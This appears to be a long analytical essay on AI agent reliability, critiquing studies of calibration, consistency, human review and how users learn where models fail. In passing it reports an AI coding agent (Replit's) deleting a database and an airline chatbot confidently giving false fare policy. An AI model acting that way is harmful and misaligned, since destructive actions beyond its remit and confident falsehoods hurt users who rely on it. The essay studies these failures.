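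Another concern is whether the rewordings kept the meaning of the original tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe filtering out very short rewordings but don't mention checking the meaning of the rest. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, which saves the agent a step. Other rewordings may have lost a detail and made a task harder.

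Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, and the researchers call it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but still have trouble with wording. The test's design may partly explain this. A fault struck 20% of tool calls, but according to the published procedure, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls. A high score with errors this rare is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with a tool that kept breaking.

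### An agent's confidence in its own work

To score confidence calibration, the researchers grouped results by stated confidence and subtracted the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 1. They found calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

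Calibration has improved partly because accuracy has. If an agent reports 90% confidence after every task but is only 40% accurate, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 50 points and its calibration score is 0.5. When a better model raises its accuracy to 80%, the gap shrinks to 10 points and the score rises to 0.9, although the agent is no better at recognising its failures. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.79 on calibration and 0.57 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 79.2%, so it would also have scored 0.79 on calibration by reporting 100% confidence every time.

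Other agents did better. One that was 68.5% accurate scored 0.97 on calibration and 0.80 on discrimination. If it had always reported full certainty, its calibration score would have been only 0.69, so its confidence ratings carried information about which answers were wrong.

For most models on τ-bench, the results with the highest confidence ratings were no more accurate than results chosen at random, so the ratings were nearly useless for deciding which results to trust. The ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better. The small sample matters here too, because an agent that always fails the same fifth of the tasks fails only five of them, and its discrimination score depends on how confident it was about those five.

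Even with large samples, these scores would not measure how well users can foresee failure. The agent gives its rating after it has finished, when it can consult the full record of its work, so the rating cannot help anyone decide whether to hand over the task. A late warning is still useful on GAIA, because the user can ignore the answer, but on τ-bench the agent may already have issued a refund. The researchers also did not ask people to make any predictions, and they leave the question of whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately to future work.

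Rabanser and colleagues defend using self-reported confidence because people using a commercial model usually cannot see its internal probabilities and can only ask it how sure it is. An open review on PREreview objects that the wording of the question can change the answer, so the scores may reflect the wording as well as the agent.

A consistent agent can still fail in ways that users can't foresee. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that fails on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" with one that fails on different tasks each time. An agent can also score 1 for consistency while failing on a fixed set of tasks that users can't identify, because the boundary between its successes and failures is too complicated for a person to learn. Task difficulty gives users a rough rule for predicting failures, since accuracy on GAIA fell as tasks required more steps, but the consistency score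 doesn't measure whether a better rule exists.

Inconsistency can help a user detect errors. If three attempts at a question give three different answers, at least two are wrong and the user knows to check. An agent that gives the same wrong answer three times provides no such warning. This check only works where repeated attempts are harmless, as with a web search, and not where each attempt has consequences, as with issuing a refund.

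### Will capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that measuring reliability separately, as they do, is unnecessary because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence.

Their formula gives the objection some support even for agents well short of perfect accuracy. The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It can never be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is overall accuracy, so an agent that is 90% accurate must score at least 0.64 for consistency, and one that is 99% accurate must score at least 0.96.

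The six most accurate agents on Princeton's dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores, and the rank correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents is about 0.88. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the reliability score includes calibration, which improves when an overconfident agent becomes more accurate. But other studies have found similar patterns using consistency alone. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared five versions of OpenAI's coding agent, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the most accurate was also the most consistent. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming inside a game engine, agents' rankings by success on a single attempt and by success on all five attempts had a correlation of 0.90.

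Even when rankings are similar, an agent may not reliably repeat many of the tasks it can solve. In *OpenGameEval*, success was about 31 points lower when a task counted only if the agent solved it on all five attempts rather than at least one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time.

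Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect them to remain so because researchers keep building harder benchmarks. When accuracy is less than perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents software engineering tasks and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus is the better choice for someone who can run several attempts and check them all, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right has a good reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied less from run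 to run than any other model's, staying within 0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied the most.

The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing. If an agent could book flights with 99.99% accuracy, a harder test would not make it worse at booking flights. Harder benchmarks matter only if people give better agents harder work, which may well happen but is a prediction about users.

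In their essay, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that unpredictable errors would stop mattering if they were rare enough. For unattended, high-stakes work, they put the threshold at "three to five nines" (99.9% to 99.999% accuracy), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does, as with the payoffs in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. At 99.9% accuracy, relying on every result is worthwhile only if the harm from one failure is less than the benefit from 999 successes, and at 99.999% the limit rises to the benefit from 99,999 successes.

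Showing that an agent had reached such a level would also be hard. To be 95% confident that an agent is at least 99.9% accurate, a tester needs to see it complete about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, and GAIA has only 165 tasks.

The three researchers don't expect agent reliability to keep improving in a straight line, although extending the essay's early results that way would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, but their data cannot settle whether it will be.

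High accuracy in a test also may not carry over to less orderly conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared agents' results on ordinary tasks and on versions that contained hazards. The five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Each of the 13 models that ran every task four times lost more tasks by failing every run than by succeeding only sometimes, so inconsistency was not the main cause of the drop. Testing with the hazards would have revealed these failures, but repeating the ordinary tasks would not. Because most of the failures were repeatable, a user could in principle have learned to expect them.

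### Human review as a backstop

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability matters more when no one checks an agent's work. When an agent assists someone, as a coding assistant does, that person reviews its output before it takes effect. They call this person a "reliability backstop", because inconsistent suggestions are then annoying but not dangerous. When an agent works unattended, as a customer-service bot does, its output is the final action. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for unattended work.

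The distinction is a good one, but it depends on whether a person has to approve each consequential action before it happens, not on the type of product. An assistant is unattended whenever it runs commands on its own. Replit's agent was a coding assistant, and no reviewer could have helped once it had deleted the database.

Even when a person must approve an action before it is taken, they have to notice that something is wrong, and some errors are harder to notice than others. A programmer may spot a badly named variable at a glance. But when a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for a family funeral, it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. He read the answer before acting on it, so in a sense a human reviewed it, but nothing in it showed that it was wrong. He bought a full-fare ticket, and the airline refused the refund. When he sued, the airline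 argued that he should have checked elsewhere, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a similar problem for professionals. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. To catch the mistake, the technician would have to know that a newer procedure exists, which is the kind of information the assistant was meant to provide. Pan, Hong and Xie also cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. A reader could have found these errors by looking up each source, but not by judging whether the text seemed plausible.

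Some failures don't show in the result. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller happens to be the right person, so a reviewer who looked only at the finished booking would approve it, even though the agent might do the same for an impostor. Catching this failure requires reading the record of what the agent did, which is harder when the agent takes its steps in a different order each time.

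If an agent is 90% accurate and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the results are still wrong. To bring that down to 0.1%, the lower end of the researchers' threshold for unattended work, the reviewer must catch 99% of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers catch. As evidence that review works as a backstop, they cite the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Adoption shows that programmers find the tools worth using, but they could still miss many of the errors.

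Pan and colleagues treat human oversight as one component of the system, which implies that its failures need measuring too. How well oversight works also depends on the agent, because a reviewer with limited time has to choose what to check. If the agent's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, the reviewer could check the low-confidence results first. If its confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right results from wrong ones, as for most models on τ-bench, a reviewer who checks half the results will see only about half the errors. With a 90% accurate agent, about 5% of all results would then be wrong and unchecked, even if the reviewer caught every error in the results they checked.

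## Learning when a simulated assistant errs

A reviewer who can't rely on an agent's confidence may still learn from experience which results to check. Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how well people do this. Players can score highly only by learning where an assistant fails.

### Marvin and the assembly line

Objects move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it, gaining 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but pays nothing. The player sees the outcome before the next object arrives.

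Each object has a few visible features, such as colour, size and shape. The game randomly sets the rule for which objects count as defective, so players can't spot a wrong recommendation by inspecting the object. They can only learn which kinds of object Marvin gets wrong. The game therefore measures how well people predict errors, but not how well they recognise an error once they see the answer.

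The researchers recruited 25 workers for each version of the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. To remove people who weren't making a real attempt, they dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, leaving about 19 per version. They compared the remaining workers with an ideal player who always knew when Marvin was wrong. At first the workers earned much less than the ideal player, especially in rounds where Marvin erred, but the gap shrank as the game went on.

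### How one worker learned about small circles

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Bansal and colleagues traced one worker's choices and inferred her beliefs from them. She accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and was soon overriding Marvin on small red circles. But she kept accepting its answers on small blue circles, and lost money on several before she learned to override those too. Then she made another mistake on a small red circle. It was only after this mistake that she seemed to combine the two lessons and override Marvin on every small circle, whatever its colour. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45, and by the end she was playing perfectly.

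Her early rule was over-fitted, because it covered only some of the cases in which Marvin failed. A player can also over-generalize, for example by distrusting Marvin on all small objects. The two mistakes aren't equally harmful. Suppose the objects come in two colours, two sizes and two shapes, with all eight combinations equally common.

| What the player overrides | Average earnings per object |
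|---|---|
| Small circles (the correct rule) | 3 cents |
| All small objects | 2 cents |
| Small red circles only | 1 cent |
| Nothing | −1 cent |

With these payoffs, too much distrust is better than too little, but it may be harder to unlearn. Overriding pays nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so a player who overrides all small objects would never learn from the payments alone that the small squares were safe.

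### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied the error boundary's parsimony (how simple it is to describe) and its stochasticity (how often errors depart from that description). They also varied the game's dimensionality (the number of features each object has).

To vary parsimony, the researchers compared one-clause rules, such as "red squares", with two-clause rules, such as "red squares and small circles". Because some features are more noticeable than others, they gave different workers equivalent rules, such as "red squares" for one and "blue circles" for another. Workers scored lower when the rule had two clauses.

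Shorter rules didn't always lead to higher scores, though. For a given number of features, scores rose when a single clause had more conditions, such as "small red circles" instead of "small circles". The extra condition makes the rule less parsimonious by the researchers' own definition, but they attribute the higher scores to the errors being more specific. Small red circles are also half as common as small circles if all combinations are equally likely, so Marvin was wrong less often unless the game adjusted the mix of objects.

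Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew. One reason may be that players had more rules to consider. With n features of two values each, there are 2n(n − 1) possible rules with two conditions, or 12 rules for three features and 180 for ten. If Marvin's errors follow two such rules at once, even three features allow 66 possible pairs of rules. Questions to a chatbot vary in topic, length, tone, language and much else, and users aren't told which features matter.

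To test stochasticity, the researchers first limited Marvin's errors to objects covered by the rule. Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of these objects, depending on the version, and always right about the rest. In all three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others. The share of workers who made the best choice hardly rose in this version and stayed close to 50%.

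This is the paper's strongest evidence that people can fail to learn where a system errs, though the payoffs may explain part of the failure. When Marvin is wrong 15% of the time, accepting its answer earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it is never wrong. Workers in the fourth version therefore had little reason to accept Marvin's answers, even outside the rule, because they lost very little by pressing "compute" every time. A test that kept the incentives equal would show more clearly whether scattered errors are hard to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper in human factors, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

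Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider these properties when choosing between models, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for errors that people can learn to predict. They add that users might cope with a more complicated error boundary if a scratchpad recorded the failures so far.

### Failures that depend on something the worker can't see

The game can also hide features that Marvin uses from players. Hiding a feature does little harm if Marvin's failures are still mostly limited to one visible kind of object. Suppose Marvin is wrong only about small red circles, but the player can't see colour. The player then sees Marvin fail on half of all small circles, apparently at random. Accepting its answer on a small circle loses 6 cents on average, so the player should override Marvin on all of them. With this strategy, the player earns an average of 3 cents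 per object across all objects, compared with 3.5 if colour were visible.

Now suppose Marvin's errors depend on a mark on the underside of the object. One object in eight has the mark, and it is equally common on every colour, size and shape. Marvin is still 87.5% accurate, but no visible feature predicts its errors, so more practice wouldn't teach the player which recommendations to reject. The player's best strategy is to accept them all, which earns an average of 1.5 cents per object.

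A failure caused by wording could resemble either case, because users can see the words they type but don't know which differences in wording matter. GPT-5.4's flips on stacked negatives are like Marvin's errors on small circles, because they occur mostly on a kind of question users can recognise. The flips in chest X-ray models are closer to the hidden-mark case, because a clinician would struggle to guess which rewordings cause them. So the argument that users can't learn where rewording will cause errors is stronger for some tasks than for others, and supporting it requires measuring where flips occur as well as how many there are.

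### When an update makes a good rule wrong

Even a perfect rule becomes out of date if the system changes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion paper from the same year, Bansal and colleagues used the same game to study what happens when a new version replaces the one people have learned. They found that a more accurate version can lower the team's score if it makes errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

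An update can make Marvin more accurate and still lower a player's earnings. Suppose a player sees eight kinds of object and has learned that Marvin fails on small circles. She earns 3 cents per object by overriding it there. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin wrong about large red squares, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 87.5%. If she keeps her old rule, she overrides Marvin on small circles, where it is now right, and accepts its answers on large red squares, where it is now wrong. Her earnings fall to half a cent per object.

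If the update had instead fixed only the small blue circles, accuracy would again be 87.5%, but the player would still earn 3 cents by following the old rule and could earn 3.5 by learning that small blue circles are now safe. Bansal and colleagues call such an update backward compatible. They measure compatibility as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 100% for this update and 83% for the one that introduced errors on large red squares. Developers can raise compatibility by penalizing errors on inputs the old version got right during training.

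People who use a chatbot through a company's website usually don't choose when the model changes. Changing a model's settings can have the same effect as updating it, as happened when Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort. In the game, at least, the damage is temporary, because players lose 16 cents for each wrong answer they accept, which shows them that the old rule no longer works.

### Learning without feedback

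Chatbot users seldom get such a clear correction. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. In 12%, the user reacted to the failure, and in the remaining 9%, the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

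A user who doesn't mention an error may still have noticed it. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so any reaction to the reply went unrecorded. If a user ran some code, saw it fail and gave up on ChatGPT, the conversation would count as an invisible failure, even though the user had received feedback as clear as Marvin's. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The cases that matter most for learning are those they call "the confidence trap", in which the AI confidently states something false and the user accepts it. These cases alone outnumbered all the visible failures.

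The labels are also uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, their agreement on which had failed and how visibly was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.84 when both worked from the same short list of signals, which they and a third model had extracted from each conversation.

To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second finding was almost guaranteed, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and could not object to them.

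Rarer failures are good for users but slow their learning. A player who needs to see ten errors to work out a rule will see them in about 40 rounds if the assistant is wrong 25% of the time, and in about 1,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

Missing feedback can also mislead users, because a user who doesn't notice an error will probably count the answer as a success. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of a user's programming questions wrong and 40% of her history questions. She notices every programming error because the code doesn't run, but only one in five of the history errors. The error rate would seem to her to be 10% in programming and 8% in history, so she would trust the assistant slightly more on history. More conversations would only make her surer of this. These figures are invented, but Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development,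 where users can test the answer and often know enough to object.

When feedback comes late, people also have to work out which earlier decision caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports that players of another game did this in a biased way. The study judged them against a sequence of moves from runs in which the AI played alone, but some players never faced that sequence of decisions. It also did not assess players' mental models, so it can't show what they believed about the AI.

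The game by Bansal and colleagues may therefore overstate how well people learn outside it, especially because its results leave out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers. If every remaining worker made the best choice by the end, the share of all workers who did so could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. Some of the dropped workers may have tried hard but failed to find the rule, which probably happened more often in the harder versions. But the game may also understate how well users cope with errors, because real users can often tell that an answer is wrong by reading it.

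### Teaching people a real model's failures

If users learn poorly from experience, someone could tell them where a model fails. This works only if a real model's errors follow rules short enough to teach. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such rules in 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the 49 curriculum standards they test. They counted a standard as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of its problems wrong.

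GPT-3.5 had five such standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A user who had learned to avoid that kind of problem would still have met nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors without warning. The researchers left out a standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, although avoiding it would have been the easiest rule to teach. They also sorted the problems only by these existing labels, so the remaining errors may follow some other pattern. Even so, the comparison suggests that as a model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to describe in a few words.

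Stringham and colleagues then tested whether teaching helps. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use an AI to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). The study had no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

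The improvement was also uneven. Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some of the descriptions too broadly, just as a player who lost money on small circles might distrust Marvin on every small object.

Earlier researchers taught people the same descriptions and found that those people did not answer more questions correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may know the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. Marvin's players never had this problem, because the "compute" button always worked. Knowing where an AI fails is less useful to someone with no good alternative to it than it was to Marvin's players.

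### Understanding how a system works

Users may also learn how a system works without learning when it fails. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a job application letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the tool produces suggestions. The tool offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

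Rismani and colleagues expected the people who had seen the longer video to catch more of these mistakes. That group understood the tool better, but its finished letters contained more language errors for their length, a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone. A follow-up analysis found that the longer-video group had also accepted more of the flawed suggestions. It rated the tool as easier to use, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of ratings tested. Rismani and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the errors is that the explanation made the tool seem more competent, so people relied on it too much.

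The result doesn't contradict the experiments with Marvin. The longer video explained how the tool generates suggestions, not where to expect mistakes, and the software chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so nobody could have learned a rule for predicting the mistakes. But anyone could find a mistake by reading carefully, and all the participants noticed that the suggestions contained some. The groups differed in how many mistakes ended up in the letters, which depends on attention and on how much people cared about the mistakes.

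There are also reasons to doubt that the explanation did any harm. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who had seen the longer video and 22% for the others. In the main study, 67% of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the group with the longer one. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but they did not check its effect on errors in the finished letters, which include participants' own mistakes.

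## Judging a language model from one answer

Marvin's players had many rounds to learn where it failed, but people often decide what to use a language model for after seeing only a few of its answers, so they have to guess how it will do on everything else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess. They call the rule behind it the human generalization function. It takes a question that someone has seen a model answer, together with the model's response, and returns that person's belief that the same model will answer a different question correctly.

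### Accuracy on the questions people choose

A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions:

accuracy on a fixed set = Σ p(x) t(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the set that question x makes up, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Outside a benchmark, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share that question x makes up of everything people hand to model f:

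accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) t(x)

Unlike p, h depends on the model, because people give each model the questions they expect it to get right.

A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and more, can't score lower on a fixed set of questions, but it can still be less accurate in use. In the researchers' example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly works out that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else. But the user wrongly concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and asks it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

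If the three kinds are equally common, the stronger model scores 67% on the fixed set and the weaker one 33%. When people use the models, the weaker one is right every time, while the stronger one is still right only 67% of the time.

Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm an error does. For every three questions, the weaker model gives one right answer and leaves two for the user to do by hand, while the stronger model gives two right answers and one wrong one. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, a right answer gains 4 and a wrong one loses 16, so the weaker model would earn 4 and the stronger one would lose 8. If a wrong answer lost less than 4, the stronger model would be the better choice. Accuracy in use doesn't reflect this tradeoff because it leaves out the questions the user does by hand.

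Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models, as long as the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof assumes that people ask the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Nobody would choose questions that way on purpose, so the proof does not show how often reversals happen.

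### What one answer does to people's beliefs

The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalize. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles and film recommendations.

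Most random pairs of questions changed no beliefs. Someone who sees a model answer a question about a television sitcom has little reason to think differently about its arithmetic. Random sampling would have wasted most of the survey, so the researchers ran it in stages. After each stage, they trained a model to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, then used more of those pairs. Of the 18,972 examples they collected, 18,480 were single judgments. For the other 492, at least eight people judged each pair, and the majority response counted as the result.

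One answer rarely changes what people believe about a model, so their starting beliefs matter a lot. A user who starts with the wrong idea of what a model can do will usually still have it after seeing an answer on another subject.

The researchers then tested whether a program could predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained on the survey. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.81, meaning that given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT rated the first as more likely to do so 81% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A simple rule that used only whether the model had answered the observed question correctly reached an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69.

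People's generalizations follow patterns, but 0.81 probably overstates how predictable they are, because the researchers tested extreme pairs, which are easier to tell apart than ordinary ones. They drew two-thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their sampling model scored as most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it scored as least likely.

BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. On 10,000 random pairs, it predicted an average chance of a belief change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One survey respondent explained their reasoning by writing, "This question is just math, it should know." Another lost confidence because the model "had a problem with an easy question", which would be a sensible inference about a person.

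Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether people's rules work better for judging other people than for judging AI. The test covered school chemistry and logic puzzles, and respondents knew only that each answer came from either a person or an AI. Their predictions were more accurate when the answers came from people. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

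### When the better model scores worse

The paper's best-known result compares eight language models by how well people's beliefs would match their performance. For each question, the score is:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is how heavily errors count. The score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, so it rises with belief in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The researchers average this over many questions and divide by the highest possible average, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

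A person who counts errors this heavily should use the model only when b ≥ α(1 − b), or equivalently b ≥ α/(1 + α). This deployment threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
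| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models where they fail.

The gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, compared with 0.103 in GPT-4's favour at 50%. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to 1 minus people's average belief that the model would answer correctly, taken over the questions it got wrong. That average works out to about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca.

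The published scores come from 500 random pairs of questions and have no error bars. If GPT-4 got 150 of the questions wrong and beliefs about those had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its score would be about 0.008, more than half the gap. But the ranking of the eight models nearly reverses between the 50% and 99% thresholds, with a rank correlation of about −0.86, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

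The researchers simulated these beliefs instead of collecting them in a survey. They had the eight models answer the questions and used BERT to predict whether people's beliefs would change, but not what they would change to. To estimate the new level of belief, the researchers started from people's initial estimates and moved them towards the survey averages, further when BERT gave a change a higher probability. The AUC of 0.81 doesn't test this last step, and the reversal is small enough that it could depend on how the step was done.

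The score can also rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one, even when the user has no false confidence in either. Imagine a user who knows that one model is 70% accurate and another is 40% accurate, but can't tell which answers are wrong. The user places 70% trust in every answer from the better model and 40% in every answer from the other. At a 50% threshold, the better model scores 0.58 and the other 0.52. At a 99% threshold, the better model scores 0.31 and the other 0.60, a far larger reversal than the one in the paper.

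The reversal can therefore arise just because people trust a better model more and can't pick out its remaining errors. That fits the argument about unpredictable failures, but it isn't evidence that people overestimate better models. Nor is it evidence of harm, because a user who insisted on 99% confidence would do all these tasks by hand. The score adds up beliefs without simulating the decision to use the model. The researchers found a similar reversal with a different score, but that score weights errors in the same way.

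The thresholds in the table may also be mislabelled. GPT-4's score falls by 0.022 between the 90% and 95% thresholds, and by 0.007 between 95% and 99%. If all the columns use the same pairs of questions, then under the formula the first drop can be at most about 1.4 times the second, but it is three times as large. The scores would fit better if the actual thresholds were stricter than the labelled ones.

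The calculus example shows how a better model can do worse in use, but the comparison of the eight models is weak evidence that this happens in practice. All eight date from 2023, and a search found no replications on newer models. People's beliefs may also have changed, since they have had several more years to use chatbots. The survey also showed people a single answer, whereas most users see many.

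### Impressions that carry over between tasks

More recent experiments show people more than one answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one AI assistant on three unrelated tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was a script that was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks. People did the tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each, and learned the correct answer after every round.

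People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was typically 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this could be that some people are more optimistic in general. But when the analysis left out people's beliefs at the end of the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task also predicted their starting beliefs about the next. Since the order of tasks was random, this suggests that experience with one task influenced beliefs about the next.

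Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are related could reasonably take poor grammar checking as a mild warning about its travel plans. Whether a 3-point carry-over is too much depends on how closely the abilities of real assistants are related, which a study with a scripted assistant can't measure.

The experiment does support an assumption Vafa and colleagues had to make, that people delegate according to what they believe. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of handing a question to the AI by nearly a fifth.

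Other studies have found similar results. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Erlei and colleagues with two independent prediction tasks. When the AI made a systematic error in one, people also delegated less to it in the other. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

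This seems to conflict with the survey, in which one answer seldom changed beliefs about an unrelated question. The amount of evidence probably explains the difference. People learn almost nothing about an assistant's arithmetic from one sitcom question, but ten results in a row leave them with a general impression of how good it is, which is a poor guide when the assistant is much better at some tasks than others.

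### Do experienced users do better?

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, controlling for people's AI literacy hardly changed the carry-over between tasks. People with higher AI literacy started with higher expectations of the AI. These expectations were too high for grammar, which the AI got wrong 70% of the time.

In the study by Stringham and colleagues, language-technology students and friends predicted GPT-3.5's failures before any teaching with 67% accuracy on their best subject and much lower accuracy on most others. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained more from the teaching (0.20, compared with 0.11 for the rest), so expertise probably helped somewhat at the start.

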